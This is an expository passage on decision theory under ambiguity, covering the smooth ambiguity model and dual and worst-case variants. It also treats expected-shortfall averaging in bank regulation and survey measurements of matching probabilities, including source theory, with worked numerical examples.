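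The model's main attraction is that it separates the ambiguity a person perceives from the person's attitude to it. Suppose the person learns that somebody coloured each of the 60 balls by tossing a fair coin. The average number of blue balls is still 30, but about 99% of the weight now lies between 20 and 40. The person's attitude is unchanged, with φ still the square root, but the value of the bet on blue rises from $1.76 to $1.99 because the weights are less spread out. In maxmin expected utility, a larger set of models can reflect either poorer information or a greater dislike of ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of an economist who asks how the best employment contract changes when the worker becomes more averse to ambiguity than the employer, while both keep the same information. There is no clear way to pose that question in the maxmin model.

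The smooth model does not in general reduce to a Choquet mapping, because a Choquet mapping gives a bet the same winning chance at every stake. With α at 0.5, the person values the $6 bet on blue like a known 0.28 chance of $6, but values a $600 bet on blue at only $8.15, like a known 0.014 chance of $600. With the square-root φ, the winning chance is about 0.29 whatever the prize, for someone whose utility equals the dollar amount.

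### Whether choices reveal the weights

Bets on which model is right are easy to settle if the models describe an urn that someone can open to count the contents, but much harder if they are theories of the climate or the economy. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid such bets by deriving the smooth model from preferences over Anscombe and Aumann's acts alone. They also study the special case where the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true model.

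Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, doubts that the model separates ambiguity from the attitude to it. Giraud (2014), in *Second order beliefs models of choice under imprecise risk*, sets out one version of the argument. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each blue or green. A draw from a second urn decides whether the two are both blue, both green or one of each. A person has symmetrical weights over these cases and prefers betting on red to betting on blue. Suppose we then tell the person that these weights are the true odds of the draw from the second urn. Epstein expects this to change neither tastes nor beliefs, so the person should still prefer red, even though red and blue now both have a known chance of 1/3.

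Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that the example poses no difficulty. As Giraud explains the reply, guessing correctly differs from knowing that the guess is correct. After the announcement, the person can multiply the two layers of odds together and put all the weight on a single model in which blue has a chance of 1/3. This rescues the smooth ambiguity model, but it makes the weights depend on whether the person regards the probabilities as fact or opinion, as well as on the probabilities themselves.

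Another difficulty is that different weights can lead to the same choices. Suppose two people have a linear φ, and one gives the 61 compositions equal weight while the other imagines the coin tosses. They make the same choices because both use the averaged model. Evren (2024), in *Second-Order Representations*, tells such people apart by how they react to news. If both learn that the urn holds at most 20 blue balls, the first lowers the chance of blue from 0.33 to 0.11, and the second only to 0.21. Evren shows that choices after such news can determine the weights uniquely, provided the person updates them by Bayes' rule.

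Evren's theory is much more general than the smooth model. It largely uses first-order dominance where the smooth model uses expected utility, and it applies dominance at two levels. A lottery that dominates another must have a higher value, and so must a compound lottery whose distribution of values across models dominates another's.

There is some evidence against smoothness as a description of behaviour. Giraud cites David Ahn and colleagues (2011), who studied portfolio choices and found that ordinary expected utility fits about 60% of subjects well, and that the smooth model cannot explain the kind of ambiguity aversion the others showed. Giraud rightly adds that a single experiment is not enough to discard the model.

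### Transforming the weights instead of the values

Yaari's dual theory distorts probabilities where expected utility bends the value of money. Iwaki and Osaki, in *The Dual Theory of the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, make the same exchange one level up. They leave the expected utilities alone and apply an increasing curve w to the weights. If utilities are not negative, the value of an act is

V(X) = ∫₀^∞ w( μ(E_π[u(X)] > t) ) dt.

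The expression inside w is the total weight of the models under which the act's expected utility exceeds t. It is a survival function, with expected utilities in place of amounts of money. A convex w expresses aversion to ambiguity, because it moves weight towards the models in which the act does badly. The table compares the two theories for the $6 bets, with equal weights on the models and utility equal to the dollar amount.

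| Bet | Averaged model | Smooth model, φ(x) = √x | Dual model, w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Blue | $2.00 | $1.76 | $1.32 |
| Blue or yellow | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Red or yellow | $4.00 | $3.91 | $3.32 |

In the dual model, the winning chance that matches a bet does not depend on the prize, so the matching chances form a capacity. But a person who follows the dual model evaluates an act under each probability model before combining the results, so their valuation can differ from the one given by the Choquet mapping for that capacity. The valuations differ, for example, for the act that pays $0, $1 and $2. With equal weights on the two probability models and w(p) = p², the dual model values this act at $1, because its mean is $1 under both.

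The same w can also be used to combine the distributions first. The chance of more than $0 is 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the model, and the higher figure gets a weight of w(1/2) = 1/4, which gives 0.575. The chance of more than $1 is 0.2 or 0.5, which likewise gives 0.275. The mean is then $0.85. Bommier's model combines the lotteries of different states by this method. Both calculations use the same models, weights, curve and attitude to money, so the 15-cent difference comes entirely from the order of the steps.

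Giraud's own model also keeps expected utility within each probability model, but it replaces μ with a capacity over the probability models. This capacity need not be a distorted probability. Giraud compares the axioms of this model with those of the smooth model. Giraud's model drops the smooth model's independence condition across probability models and lets the person merge the two layers of probability, which the smooth model does not allow.

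### Dominance-ranked weights and asset values

The smooth model can also be read as changing the weights on the models. In *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, Heal and Lucchetta (2026) rank a continuum of models by the expected utility they give an investor, from worst to best. They then multiply each model's weight by the slope of φ at that expected utility and rescale the weights to sum to 1. The same adjustment appears when calculating how much of an asset an ambiguity-averse investor should hold.

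If φ is concave, its slope falls as expected utility rises, so the ratio of adjusted to original weight falls from the worst model to the best. The adjustment therefore raises the weights of models up to some point in this ranking and lowers the weights of those beyond it. The total weight from the worst model up to any given model is then at least as high as before, which means that the original weights first-order dominate the adjusted ones.

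For the bet on blue with exponential φ and α at 0.5, the adjustment lowers the average number of blue balls from 30 to 20.3 and the expected payoff from $2 to $1.35. Heal and Lucchetta write an asset's value as its value under the original weights minus a cost of uncertainty, which is $0.65 here. This cost is positive because the original weights dominate the adjusted ones, and it equals the area between the two cumulative curves of weights, with the gap at each model multiplied by the rate at which the payoff rises there.

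The adjusted weights depend on the bet, so they are not beliefs about the urn. For a bet on yellow, the ranking of the compositions reverses, and the same person acts as if there were 39.7 blue balls on average. The $1.35 is the rate at which this person, if already holding the bet, would pay for slightly more of it. The whole bet is worth $1.67 to them.

Heal and Lucchetta also argue that payoffs that curve upwards, such as those of research projects, reduce the effect of ambiguity. In their formula, ambiguity takes a smaller amount off the value of a convex payoff than off that of a straight-line payoff that rises equally fast at the best model. But the convex payoff can lose a larger share of its value. Suppose models are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and adjusted weights fall off as e^(−2θ), where θ is the position of the model. A payoff of θ then loses 31% of its value, and a payoff of θ²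 loses 44%.

They conclude that greater ambiguity aversion reduces demand for the asset. If the investor is risk-neutral within each model, this follows from ordinary portfolio theory, with φ as the utility function. The conclusion can fail for investors who are also risk-averse, as Christian Gollier showed for the smooth model in 2011 and as Iwaki and Osaki note for the dual model. It fails because these investors do not always put more money into an asset when its return is replaced by one that dominates it.

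An investor with utility −1/W², where W is wealth, would put 10% of their wealth into an asset that is equally likely to lose the whole stake or to earn eight times the stake. If the gain were 64 times the stake, the return would dominate the original return, but the investor would put in only 4.4%, because a smaller stake would already yield a large gain if the asset succeeds. If the investor doesn't know which gain is right, greater ambiguity aversion shifts weight to the model with the smaller gain and raises the holding towards 10%.

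Iwaki and Osaki rule out such cases by requiring that first-order dominance ranks the returns under the different models and that the investor's relative risk aversion is below 1. Relative risk aversion, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when wealth rises by 1%, is 3 in the example.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

A person who wants to aggregate first, without being cautious, can average the models' probabilities or their quantiles. For the act that pays $0, $1 or $2, averaging the probabilities gives 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Averaging the quantiles means averaging the two models' payoffs at each probability level. Up to level 0.2, both payoffs are $0. From 0.2 to 0.5 they are $0 and $1 respectively, from 0.5 to 0.8 they are $2 and $1, and above 0.8 both are $2.

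| Method | $0 | $0.50 | $1 | $1.50 | $2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 0.35 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.35 | $1.00 | 0.70 |
| Averaging quantiles | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | $1.00 | 0.55 |

Both methods respect dominance, in the sense that improving the act under either model never worsens the average. But the quantile average assigns a 60% probability to two amounts the act never pays, and no probability to $1, which it may well pay.

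As with the quantile average for bet B, the result depends on the scale. Suppose the person has square-root utility. If they average quantiles in dollars and then compute expected utility, the act is worth $0.74 to them. If they convert dollars to utility before averaging, it is worth $0.63. They would therefore refuse a sure $0.70 in place of the act in the first case and accept it in the second. Averaging probabilities gives $0.63 on either scale, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

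Forecasters have studied the same choice, but with the aim of predicting accurately. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call averaging probabilities vertical and averaging quantiles horizontal, after the direction of averaging on a graph of cumulative distributions. Their example uses two normal distributions with means of −0.15 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging them vertically gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of 0.18, while averaging them horizontally gives a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

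Averaging forecasters' probabilities and averaging their quantiles always give distributions with the same mean. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) gives the usual argument for averaging quantiles, which is that the result is sharper and keeps the shape that the components share. Whether sharper is better depends on how well calibrated the forecasters are. If each is well calibrated, the average of their probabilities tends to be too wide, but if each is overconfident, the average of their quantiles can be overconfident too.

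The evidence is mixed. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities for professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies of expert judgement and found that, in 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average is statistically accurate. Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a slanted line instead, at an angle determined from past data. The result has a lower variance than the vertical (probability) average and, under certain assumptions, a higher variance than the horizontal (quantile) average.

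These results give little guidance on which average a decision-maker should use. An economy can grow by any amount between two forecasts, so a forecast between them is not absurd, but a bet that pays $0, $1 or $2 cannot pay $1.50.

### Why averaging expected shortfalls rewards ambiguity

For someone who maximises expected utility, averaging expected utilities across models gives the same result as computing expected utility under the averaged model. In the example above, both come to 0.795.

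Van Oosten and Wang proved in October 2026 that nothing else has this property. Suppose a person finds the certainty equivalent of an act under each model, converts these amounts to some increasing scale, averages them and converts the average back. Suppose also that the result always equals the act's certainty equivalent under a single model, which the person derives from the weights. The only restriction on this single model is that it must agree with the weighted models wherever they all agree. If there are uncountably many states, the person must then be an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is that scale, and the single model must be the averaged one.

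This limits how far we can generalize the smooth model. In the working version of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues suggested that rank-dependent utility could replace expected utility within each model. We can write down such a formula, but under it no φ makes the person neutral to ambiguity in the sense of just using the averaged model.

The problem matters in practice for bank regulation, because regulators use expected shortfall to measure market risk. A bank that is unsure of its model might compute expected shortfall under each candidate model and average the results. To include expected shortfall, Van Oosten and Wang relax their definition of a statistic, so that one distribution can strictly dominate another and still receive the same score.

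Suppose a loan loses $100 if the borrower defaults and nothing otherwise. Two equally weighted models put the chance of default at 0 and 8%. Expected shortfall at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. It is $0 under the first model and $100 under the second, where defaults fill all of the worst 5%, so the average of the two expected shortfalls is $50. Averaging the models first gives a 4% chance of default. Defaults then fill four fifths of the worst 5%, and expected shortfall is $80.

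The bank thus needs less capital if it says it cannot choose between 0 and 8% than if it settles on 4%. Van Oosten and Wang prove more generally that, for a given averaged model, spreading the weights further apart never raises the average of the expected shortfalls. A bank could therefore reduce its requirement by adopting widely spread weights, which is the opposite of what a regulator wants when the economy is hard to assess.

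This happens because averaging the models first pools all their cases before the worst 5% are selected, so most of those can come from the bad model. Averaging expected shortfall model by model instead uses the worst 5% from each, including harmless cases from the good model. We can also see this from the quantiles. Expected shortfall is an average of quantiles, so averaging it across models is equivalent to averaging the quantiles first. In the example, this replaces a possible loss of $100 with an 8% chance of losing $50, an amount the loan can never lose.

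### From weighted models to a worst case

Van Oosten and Wang's remedy is to use the weights to choose which models to consider, and then to evaluate the act under the worst of them. They call a rule for choosing the models an *ambiguity iron*. It must meet four conditions, which guarantee that the valuation behaves sensibly whatever statistic the person uses.

| Case | Set of models | Valuation of an act |
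|---|---|---|
| The person is sure of one model | That model alone | The ordinary value under that model |
| The person is neutral to ambiguity | The averaged model alone | The ordinary value under the averaged model |
| The person becomes more averse to ambiguity | Never loses a model | Never becomes more favourable |
| The weights spread out around the same average | Never loses a model | Never becomes more favourable |

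The smooth model satisfies the conditions on valuation when the person maximises expected utility. Averaging expected shortfalls violates the second and fourth of these conditions. The conditions on the set also exclude a common method in robust statistics, which uses the set of all models within a fixed distance of the averaged one. That set stays wide even when the person is sure of one model. The method instead addresses the possibility that all the person's models are wrong.

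To build an iron, Van Oosten and Wang take a concave, continuous curve g from 0 to 1 and consider every reweighting of the models that gives each group of models with original weight w a new weight of at most g(w). The set consists of the averaged models that these reweightings produce. The simplest curve is g(x) = min(x/(1 − β), 1), with β between 0 and 1, which lets the weight of any group grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β).

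For the loan, the two models start with weights of 1/2. If β is 0, we get the averaged model again, with an expected shortfall of $80. If β is 0.1, the bad model's weight can rise to 0.556, which makes the highest chance of default 4.4% and the expected shortfall $89. If β is 0.2, the weight can reach 0.625, the chance 5% and the expected shortfall $100, so ambiguity now raises the capital requirement.

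Because the person starts from weights, the set shrinks as evidence comes in. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and the person at first considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. With β at 0.6, the set runs from 0.2 to 0.8. After two heads and two tails, Bayes' rule concentrates the weights, and the set runs from 0.31 to 0.69. After five of each, it runs from 0.36 to 0.64. The average chance stays at 1/2, but the most that someone who values every dollar equally would pay for a $100 bet on heads rises from $20 to $31 and then to $36. The ordinary maxmin model has no rule for how the set should change with data.

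When the statistic is expected utility, the worst case over the set gives the same value as the dual smooth model, with w(p) = 1 − g(1 − p). The worst-case criterion therefore extends that model to people who judge known risks by something other than expected utility. When the statistic is value-at-risk, we can also aggregate first, as we could with the first-order infimum. For each amount, we combine the models' probabilities of exceeding it, using the distorted weights, and then read the quantile off the resulting distribution. Aggregating first again doesn't work in general for expected shortfall.

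Van Oosten and Wang illustrate the method with two simulated assets that have the same distribution under the averaged model. The investor knows the distribution of the first asset but is unsure of the mean return on the second. An investor who minimises expected shortfall and is neutral to ambiguity splits the money equally between them. As β rises, the best portfolio shifts steadily towards holding only the first asset. If the investor is about equally unsure of both assets, raising β hardly changes the equal split.

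## Measuring how people turn ambiguous events into probabilities

The urn example assumed a capacity, but economists can measure a real person's capacity by finding their matching probabilities. The matching probability of an event is the known chance of winning a prize that the person finds exactly as good as a bet that pays the same prize if the event happens. If the person uses a Choquet mapping whose capacity agrees with known probabilities, their matching probabilities determine the distribution of every act.

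### Finding a matching probability

*The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) reports matching probabilities from a survey of Dutch households.

1. The respondent chooses between two ways of winning €20. One pays if an uncertain event occurs, such as €1,000 in the Amsterdam stock index growing to more than €1,100 within six months. The other pays if a wheel of fortune with an even chance of winning stops in the right place.

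2. If the respondent picks the wheel, the next question lowers its chance of winning. If the respondent picks the stock bet, the next question raises it.

3. Three or four choices confine the matching probability to an interval between 0.01 and 0.1 wide, and the researchers take the midpoint.

For example, if someone prefers the wheel when it offers a 50% or 40% chance of winning, but prefers the stock bet when the wheel offers 30%, their matching probability is between 30% and 40%. The midpoint, 35%, is used as the estimate.

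Picking the stock bet leads to a better wheel, so a respondent might pretend to prefer the stock bet to get one. To prevent this, a random number generator, which the respondent starts before the first choice, selects the question that will count for payment and displays it as a meaningless string of characters. Answers then cannot affect which question counts. If a respondent's answers never lead to the selected question, it appears at the end. Selecting the question in advance also makes respondents less likely to treat the random selection as a hedge against ambiguity.

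To see why utility does not matter, let W(E) be the weight a person gives to event E, and w(p) the weight the person gives to a known chance p. Indifference means that

W(E)u(20) + [1 − W(E)]u(0) = w(p)u(20) + [1 − w(p)]u(0).

The same two utilities appear on both sides, so the equation holds exactly when W(E) = w(p), whatever the utility function. If the person also distorts known probabilities, so that W(E) = w(ν(E)) for a capacity ν, then p = ν(E) and the distortion cancels out too.

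This works only if the weight of an event does not depend on the prize. In the smooth ambiguity model, the weight can vary with the prize, as in the earlier example where a bet on blue matched a much lower known chance of winning when the prize was $600 than when it was $6. When the weight varies, a matching probability is valid only for the prize used to measure it.

### Two indices that need no beliefs

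A matching probability of 0.35 for strong growth in the stock index may reflect doubts about the index, a dislike of unknown odds, or both. In urn experiments, researchers can use the symmetry of the colours to control for beliefs. Natural events usually lack this symmetry, so *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proposes two indices that work without it.

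We split the possibilities into three events and measure the matching probability of each event and of each pair of events. Let m₁ be the average for the single events and m₂ the average for the pairs. The indices are

ambiguity aversion = 1 − m₁ − m₂

insensitivity = 1 − 3(m₂ − m₁).

Someone who is neutral to ambiguity has matching probabilities that equal their beliefs. These average 1/3 for the three single events and 2/3 for the pairs, so both indices are 0. The first index is positive if the matching probabilities of an event and its complement sum to less than 1 on average. The second is positive if matching probabilities change too little with likelihood, and equals 1 if single events and pairs have the same average matching probability.

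Beliefs cancel because the probabilities of three such events always sum to 1, and those of the three pairs to 2. Suppose a person with beliefs P has matching probabilities m(E) = c + sP(E). Then m₁ = c + s/3 and m₂ = c + 2s/3, so aversion is 1 − 2c − s and insensitivity is 1 − s, whatever P is. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) generalises the method to other sets of events for which beliefs cancel. The indices are valid under all popular theories of ambiguity and do not assume expected utility for known risks.

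For the urn's capacity, the averages are 0.288 for single colours and 0.621 for pairs, so aversion is 0.091 and insensitivity is 0. The aversion comes entirely from blue and yellow, because the value of each plus the value of its complement is 0.863, while the sum for red is 1.

This person sees ambiguity even though their insensitivity is 0. The measures in the capacity's core differ by up to 0.137 in the probability they give to blue, and by the same amount for yellow. The person always uses the lowest probability, which lowers the values of single colours and pairs by the same amount on average and so leaves the gap between them unchanged.

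### What Dutch households chose

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, found that people with higher insensitivity were less likely to invest in the stock market. Ambiguity aversion was also associated with a lower likelihood of investing, but only among people who perceived stock returns as highly ambiguous. This makes sense because a dislike of ambiguity should affect a decision to invest only if the investor sees the investment as ambiguous.

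Von Gaudecker and colleagues used bets on the stock market itself. They surveyed the people who make financial decisions in their households, in six waves from November 2018 to May 2021, and analysed responses from 2,177 of them. The table compares the average matching probabilities with how often each event occurred over half-year periods from 1999 to 2019.

| Value of €1,000 after six months | Average matching probability | Historical frequency |
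|---|---|---|
| More than €1,100 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Less than €950 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| €950 to €1,100 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| At most €1,100 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| At least €950 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Less than €950 or more than €1,100 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

These averages give an aversion of about 0.07 and an insensitivity of 0.78. Respondents valued the two extreme events at 0.36 each, but the event that one or the other would happen at only 0.42. On average, they sought ambiguity when an event was unlikely and avoided it when an event was likely. Optimism about the stock market cannot explain this, since they overvalued large losses as well as large gains. Their average estimates of how often the three single events had occurred in the past were 0.31, 0.22 and 0.47, all below the matching probabilities.

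Maxmin expected utility, a purely cautious rule, does not describe the average respondent. Under this rule, a matching probability is the lowest probability that any model in a set gives to the event. For three events that do not overlap, these lowest probabilities can sum to at most 1, but the average matching probabilities sum to 1.28. Maxmin may still describe some individuals, and the result doesn't show whether people ought to be cautious.

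The answers also contain errors. Respondents valued "€950 to €1,100" at 0.56 and "at most €1,100" at 0.52, although the second bet wins whenever the first does. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore fit the line c + sP(E), plus a random error, to each person's answers. They rule out negative values and slopes above 1, which limits insensitivity to between 0 and 1. Average insensitivity falls to 0.58. They also halve the aversion index, so the urn's 0.091 would be 0.046. Average aversion on this scale is 0.034.

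Someone with the median insensitivity (0.6) and median aversion (0.028) treats an event they consider 25% likely like a known 37% chance, a 50% event like a 47% chance, and a 75% event like a 57% chance.

One drawback of the restriction is that the model cannot represent the person with the urn's capacity, whose best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and a negative intercept. That person knows the chance of red exactly and is unsure only about the other two colours, whereas every event in the survey is ambiguous.

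### How stable the attitudes are

People's answers in the first three waves only weakly predict their answers in the last three. The simple correlation is about 0.25 for aversion and 0.36 for insensitivity, similar to what other studies find for risk aversion. Much of this weakness comes from measurement error, which von Gaudecker and colleagues correct for by using each person's answers in a second early wave to separate lasting differences from noise. The coefficients then rise to between 0.95 and 0.99, which suggests that the underlying attitudes hardly change over time. The correction assumes that errors in different waves are unrelated, so someone who misunderstood the task in the same way every time would also appear to have stable attitudes.

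In November 2019 the respondents also bet on the temperature of the coming winter. With a similar correction, aversion to ambiguity about the stock market predicted aversion to ambiguity about the climate almost one for one (coefficient 1.04). The coefficient for insensitivity was 0.60, and average insensitivity was 0.05 higher for the climate bets. Aversion therefore looks like a general trait, while insensitivity depends partly on what the bet is about.

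Von Gaudecker and colleagues sort the respondents into four types.

| Type | Share | Aversion (halved scale) | Insensitivity | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Noisy | 20% | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The near-neutral group was the most educated and numerate, and the noisy group was the oldest and least numerate. The averse group was 23 percentage points less likely than the near-neutral group to own risky financial assets, and the gap was still 8 points after controlling for wealth, education, numeracy, risk aversion and other factors. These are correlations, but they show that bets for €20 can help predict how people invest their savings. The average respondent is a poor guide to individuals, since fewer than a third of respondents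 are in the averse group.

### What makes people insensitive

Some theories treat insensitivity as a sign of how much ambiguity a person perceives. Take the ε-contamination model again, with a best guess Q that has weight 1 − ε in every mixture. An event's probability then ranges from (1 − ε)Q(E) to (1 − ε)Q(E) + ε, an interval of length ε. If the person gives weight h to the lower end and 1 − h to the upper end, the matching probability is

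m(E) = (1 − ε)Q(E) + (1 − h)ε.

The slope is 1 − ε, so the insensitivity index is ε, the length of the interval. The aversion index, before halving, is ε(2h − 1). Under maxmin expected utility, h is 1 and the two indices are equal. The median estimates for the Dutch respondents correspond to an h of about 0.55, which puts nearly as much weight on the best case as on the worst.

*Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity* (Henkel, 2022) tested this interpretation in a preregistered experiment on weather events. Subjects gave their best guess of an event's probability and then said how precise they thought it was, which yields an interval. The average length of these intervals had a correlation of between 0.40 and 0.54 with the likelihood insensitivity of the same subjects' bets. Interval length was unrelated to ambiguity aversion.

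Henkel also moved the weather events further into the future, which made subjects less sure of the probabilities. Insensitivity rose most among subjects whose intervals grew most, and did not rise among those whose intervals barely changed. This is better evidence than a correlation across people because it compares the same subjects at different levels of ambiguity.

Perceived ambiguity is unlikely to fully explain insensitivity, however. Henkel cites Baillon and colleagues' finding that time pressure increased insensitivity but not aversion. A deadline makes it harder to think about the odds but does not change the available information. People are also insensitive to known probabilities, where there is no ambiguity to perceive.

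### A probability for each source of uncertainty

*Revealed Likelihood and Knightian Uncertainty* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) discusses a two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem. One urn holds 50 white and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportion. People often prefer to bet on white from the known urn rather than the unknown one, and do the same for black. As with the three-colour urn, no single probability measure fits both choices.

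But someone who makes these choices may be indifferent between betting on white and on black from the unknown urn, as if each had a chance of 1/2. Chew and Sagi build on this observation. In their example, 50 numbered balls are red and another 50 are blue or green in unknown proportion. A person may be willing to swap the prizes on blue and green, and on any two groups of 25 red balls, yet find no group of red balls exchangeable with green.

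Roughly, Chew and Sagi call a collection of events a *small world* if it is as large as possible while still allowing the person to compare any two of its events through such swaps. Under weak conditions, the person is probabilistically sophisticated within each small world. In *Small worlds* (2008), they use this to model people whose attitude to risk depends on the source of the uncertainty. Ambiguity aversion then means being more averse to risk from one source than from another.

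Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Source Theory*, turn the idea into a model that is easier to apply. Each source S, such as an urn or a stock index, has its own probability measure P_S and its own weighting curve w_S, so an event from that source has weight w_S(P_S(E)). If w is the curve for known probabilities, the matching probability is

m(E) = φ_S(P_S(E)), where φ_S = w⁻¹ ∘ w_S.

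In other words, we find the event's weight and then look up the known probability that has the same weight. Applying φ_S to the survival function of an act gives the act a distribution:

S(x) = φ_S(P_S(X > x)).

This is a Choquet mapping whose capacity is a distorted probability, with a different distortion for each source. Rank-dependent utility with the curve w can evaluate the distribution in the second step.

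The 2023 draft of *Source Theory* gives fitted curves for one subject who bet on the CAC 40, a French stock index, in an earlier experiment. The curve for the index is w_S(p) = exp(−1.14(−ln p)^0.15), and the curve for known probabilities is w(p) = exp(−1.06(−ln p)^0.47). Together they imply the values below.

| Probability | Weight if the odds are known | Weight for the CAC 40 | Matching probability |
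|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The subject distorts known odds, and distorts the odds for the index even more. The last column shows only the subject's attitude to ambiguity, with the distortion of known odds removed.

Aversion alone does not capture a person's attitude to ambiguity. Suppose someone has matching probabilities of 0.3 for a 10% event and 0.7 for a 90% event. These sum to 1, so the person shows no aversion but is still far from neutral to ambiguity. Baillon and colleagues prove that aversion and insensitivity together are enough. Under their other assumptions, a person who shows the same aversion and the same insensitivity towards two sources, as defined by comparing bets on all the sources' events, has the same weighting curve for both.

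Insensitivity also explains how people respond to losses. In two experiments with bets on stock indices, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found that people avoided ambiguity when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely, and sought it when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely. A single Choquet mapping can produce this fourfold pattern. If the French subject's mapping also applied to losses, it would turn a 90% chance of avoiding a loss into 0.57, so the remaining 10% chance of a loss would count as 1 − 0.57, or 0.43. A 90% chance of a loss would count as only 0.78.

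The best-known evidence for separate curves comes from Tversky and Fox (1995), who found that basketball fans avoided ambiguity in Ellsberg's urns but sought it when betting on basketball games. This seems to conflict with the Dutch finding that aversion carries over from the stock market to the climate. Other studies have found that people prefer to bet on subjects they feel they know well, and the fans presumably felt they knew basketball well. Most people may feel they know no more about next winter's temperature than about the stock market, so the Dutch survey may not have included a source for which aversion would change.

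One limitation of source theory is that an act may depend on several sources at once. In Ellsberg's urn, someone who makes the typical choices treats red differently from blue and yellow, so "red or blue" combines two sources. A probability and a curve for each source do not determine the value of that combination.

Second, the theory assumes cumulative dominance, which extends a person's ranking of bets to acts with more than two payoffs. Sarin and Wakker warn that this condition lacks the normative appeal of stochastic dominance because it does not follow from statewise dominance. Matching probabilities come from bets with two outcomes, so they cannot test the assumption.

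### When people violate dominance

Every two-step theory that uses a statistic requires people to respect first-order dominance when the odds are known. By 1986, Tversky and Kahneman had found that people do so when dominance is easy to see but often fail when it is hidden. In Birnbaum and Navarrete's experiment, most subjects chose the dominated lottery. We can make the dominance easy to see by rewriting the two lotteries in a table where each column has the same probability for both.

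| Lottery | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominating | $12 | $14 | $96 | $96 |
| Dominated | $12 | $12 | $90 | $96 |

In this form, it is easy to see that the first lottery is at least as good in every column. But the subjects saw a version with equal prizes merged, in which the dominating lottery had two small prizes and one large one, and the dominated lottery had one small prize and two large ones.

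A rule that weights each probability separately predicts the mistake. With Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61 weighting curve and money taken at face value, it scores the dominated lottery at 76.8 and the dominating one at 71.7 when the lotteries are merged. With the four columns, the same rule scores the dominating lottery higher, at 78.8 to 77.8. Economists abandoned separate weights because they violate dominance, but people violate dominance here too. Rank-dependent utility gives the same answer for both layouts, so it cannot explain the mistake.

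Because the odds were known, these choices are evidence against the second step of the procedure but do not show how people turn ambiguous acts into distributions. They also do not show that people reject dominance as a standard, since the mistake depends on a layout that hides it.

The Dutch survey by von Gaudecker and colleagues provides evidence about the first step. A bet on a larger event pays at least as much in every state as the same bet on a smaller event inside it, so a monotone mapping must give the larger event at least as high a matching probability. Respondents gave the larger event a lower matching probability in 14% of comparisons, and in each wave 55% of them did so at least once.

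Random error explains much of this. The rate was 10% for a pair of events that respondents thought had occurred 69% and 22% of the time, but 24% for a pair they put at 69% and 47%. Errors of a given size should reverse close values more often than distant ones. The rate was also about twice as high in the noisy group as in the others. Respondents compared each event only with the wheel, so they might well have chosen the larger event if the survey had offered both. The finding therefore gives little reason to doubt that monotonicity describes what people want, but one person's raw answers often fail to form a capacity.

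### Allais and Ellsberg choices in the same people

In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva report that subjects in their 2015 experiment who made Allais's choices were significantly more likely to make Ellsberg's choices too. This is a problem for theories that allow only one of the two patterns, such as Choquet expected utility and probabilistic sophistication. A model that applies a capacity and then rank-dependent utility allows both, but it does not predict that they occur together, because the capacity and the weighting curve can vary independently.

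One possible explanation is a general pessimism that affects known and unknown odds alike. In Dean and Ortoleva's model, a person evaluates ambiguous acts by the worst of several probability measures, and known lotteries by the worst of several convex distortions. A single axiom, a preference for hedging, produces both kinds of caution. But the correlation does not establish that pessimism is the common cause. For instance, people who find the questions confusing might depart from expected utility in both tasks.

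Their model also shows that pessimism about unknown odds need not lead to Ellsberg's choices. Suppose a person thinks the chance of white in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, and squares known probabilities. A bet on either colour has a weight of 0.4 if it is from the unknown urn but only 0.5², or 0.25, if it is from the known urn, so the person prefers the unknown urn.

The matching probability of each colour in the unknown urn is the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. The two add up to 1.26, which is more than 1, so the person counts as ambiguity seeking despite judging every ambiguous bet by its worst case. This happens because matching probabilities measure a person's attitude to ambiguity relative to their attitude to known odds, and this person is even more pessimistic about the wheel than about the urn.

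## Comparing the mappings: ambiguity attitude, risk attitude and diversification

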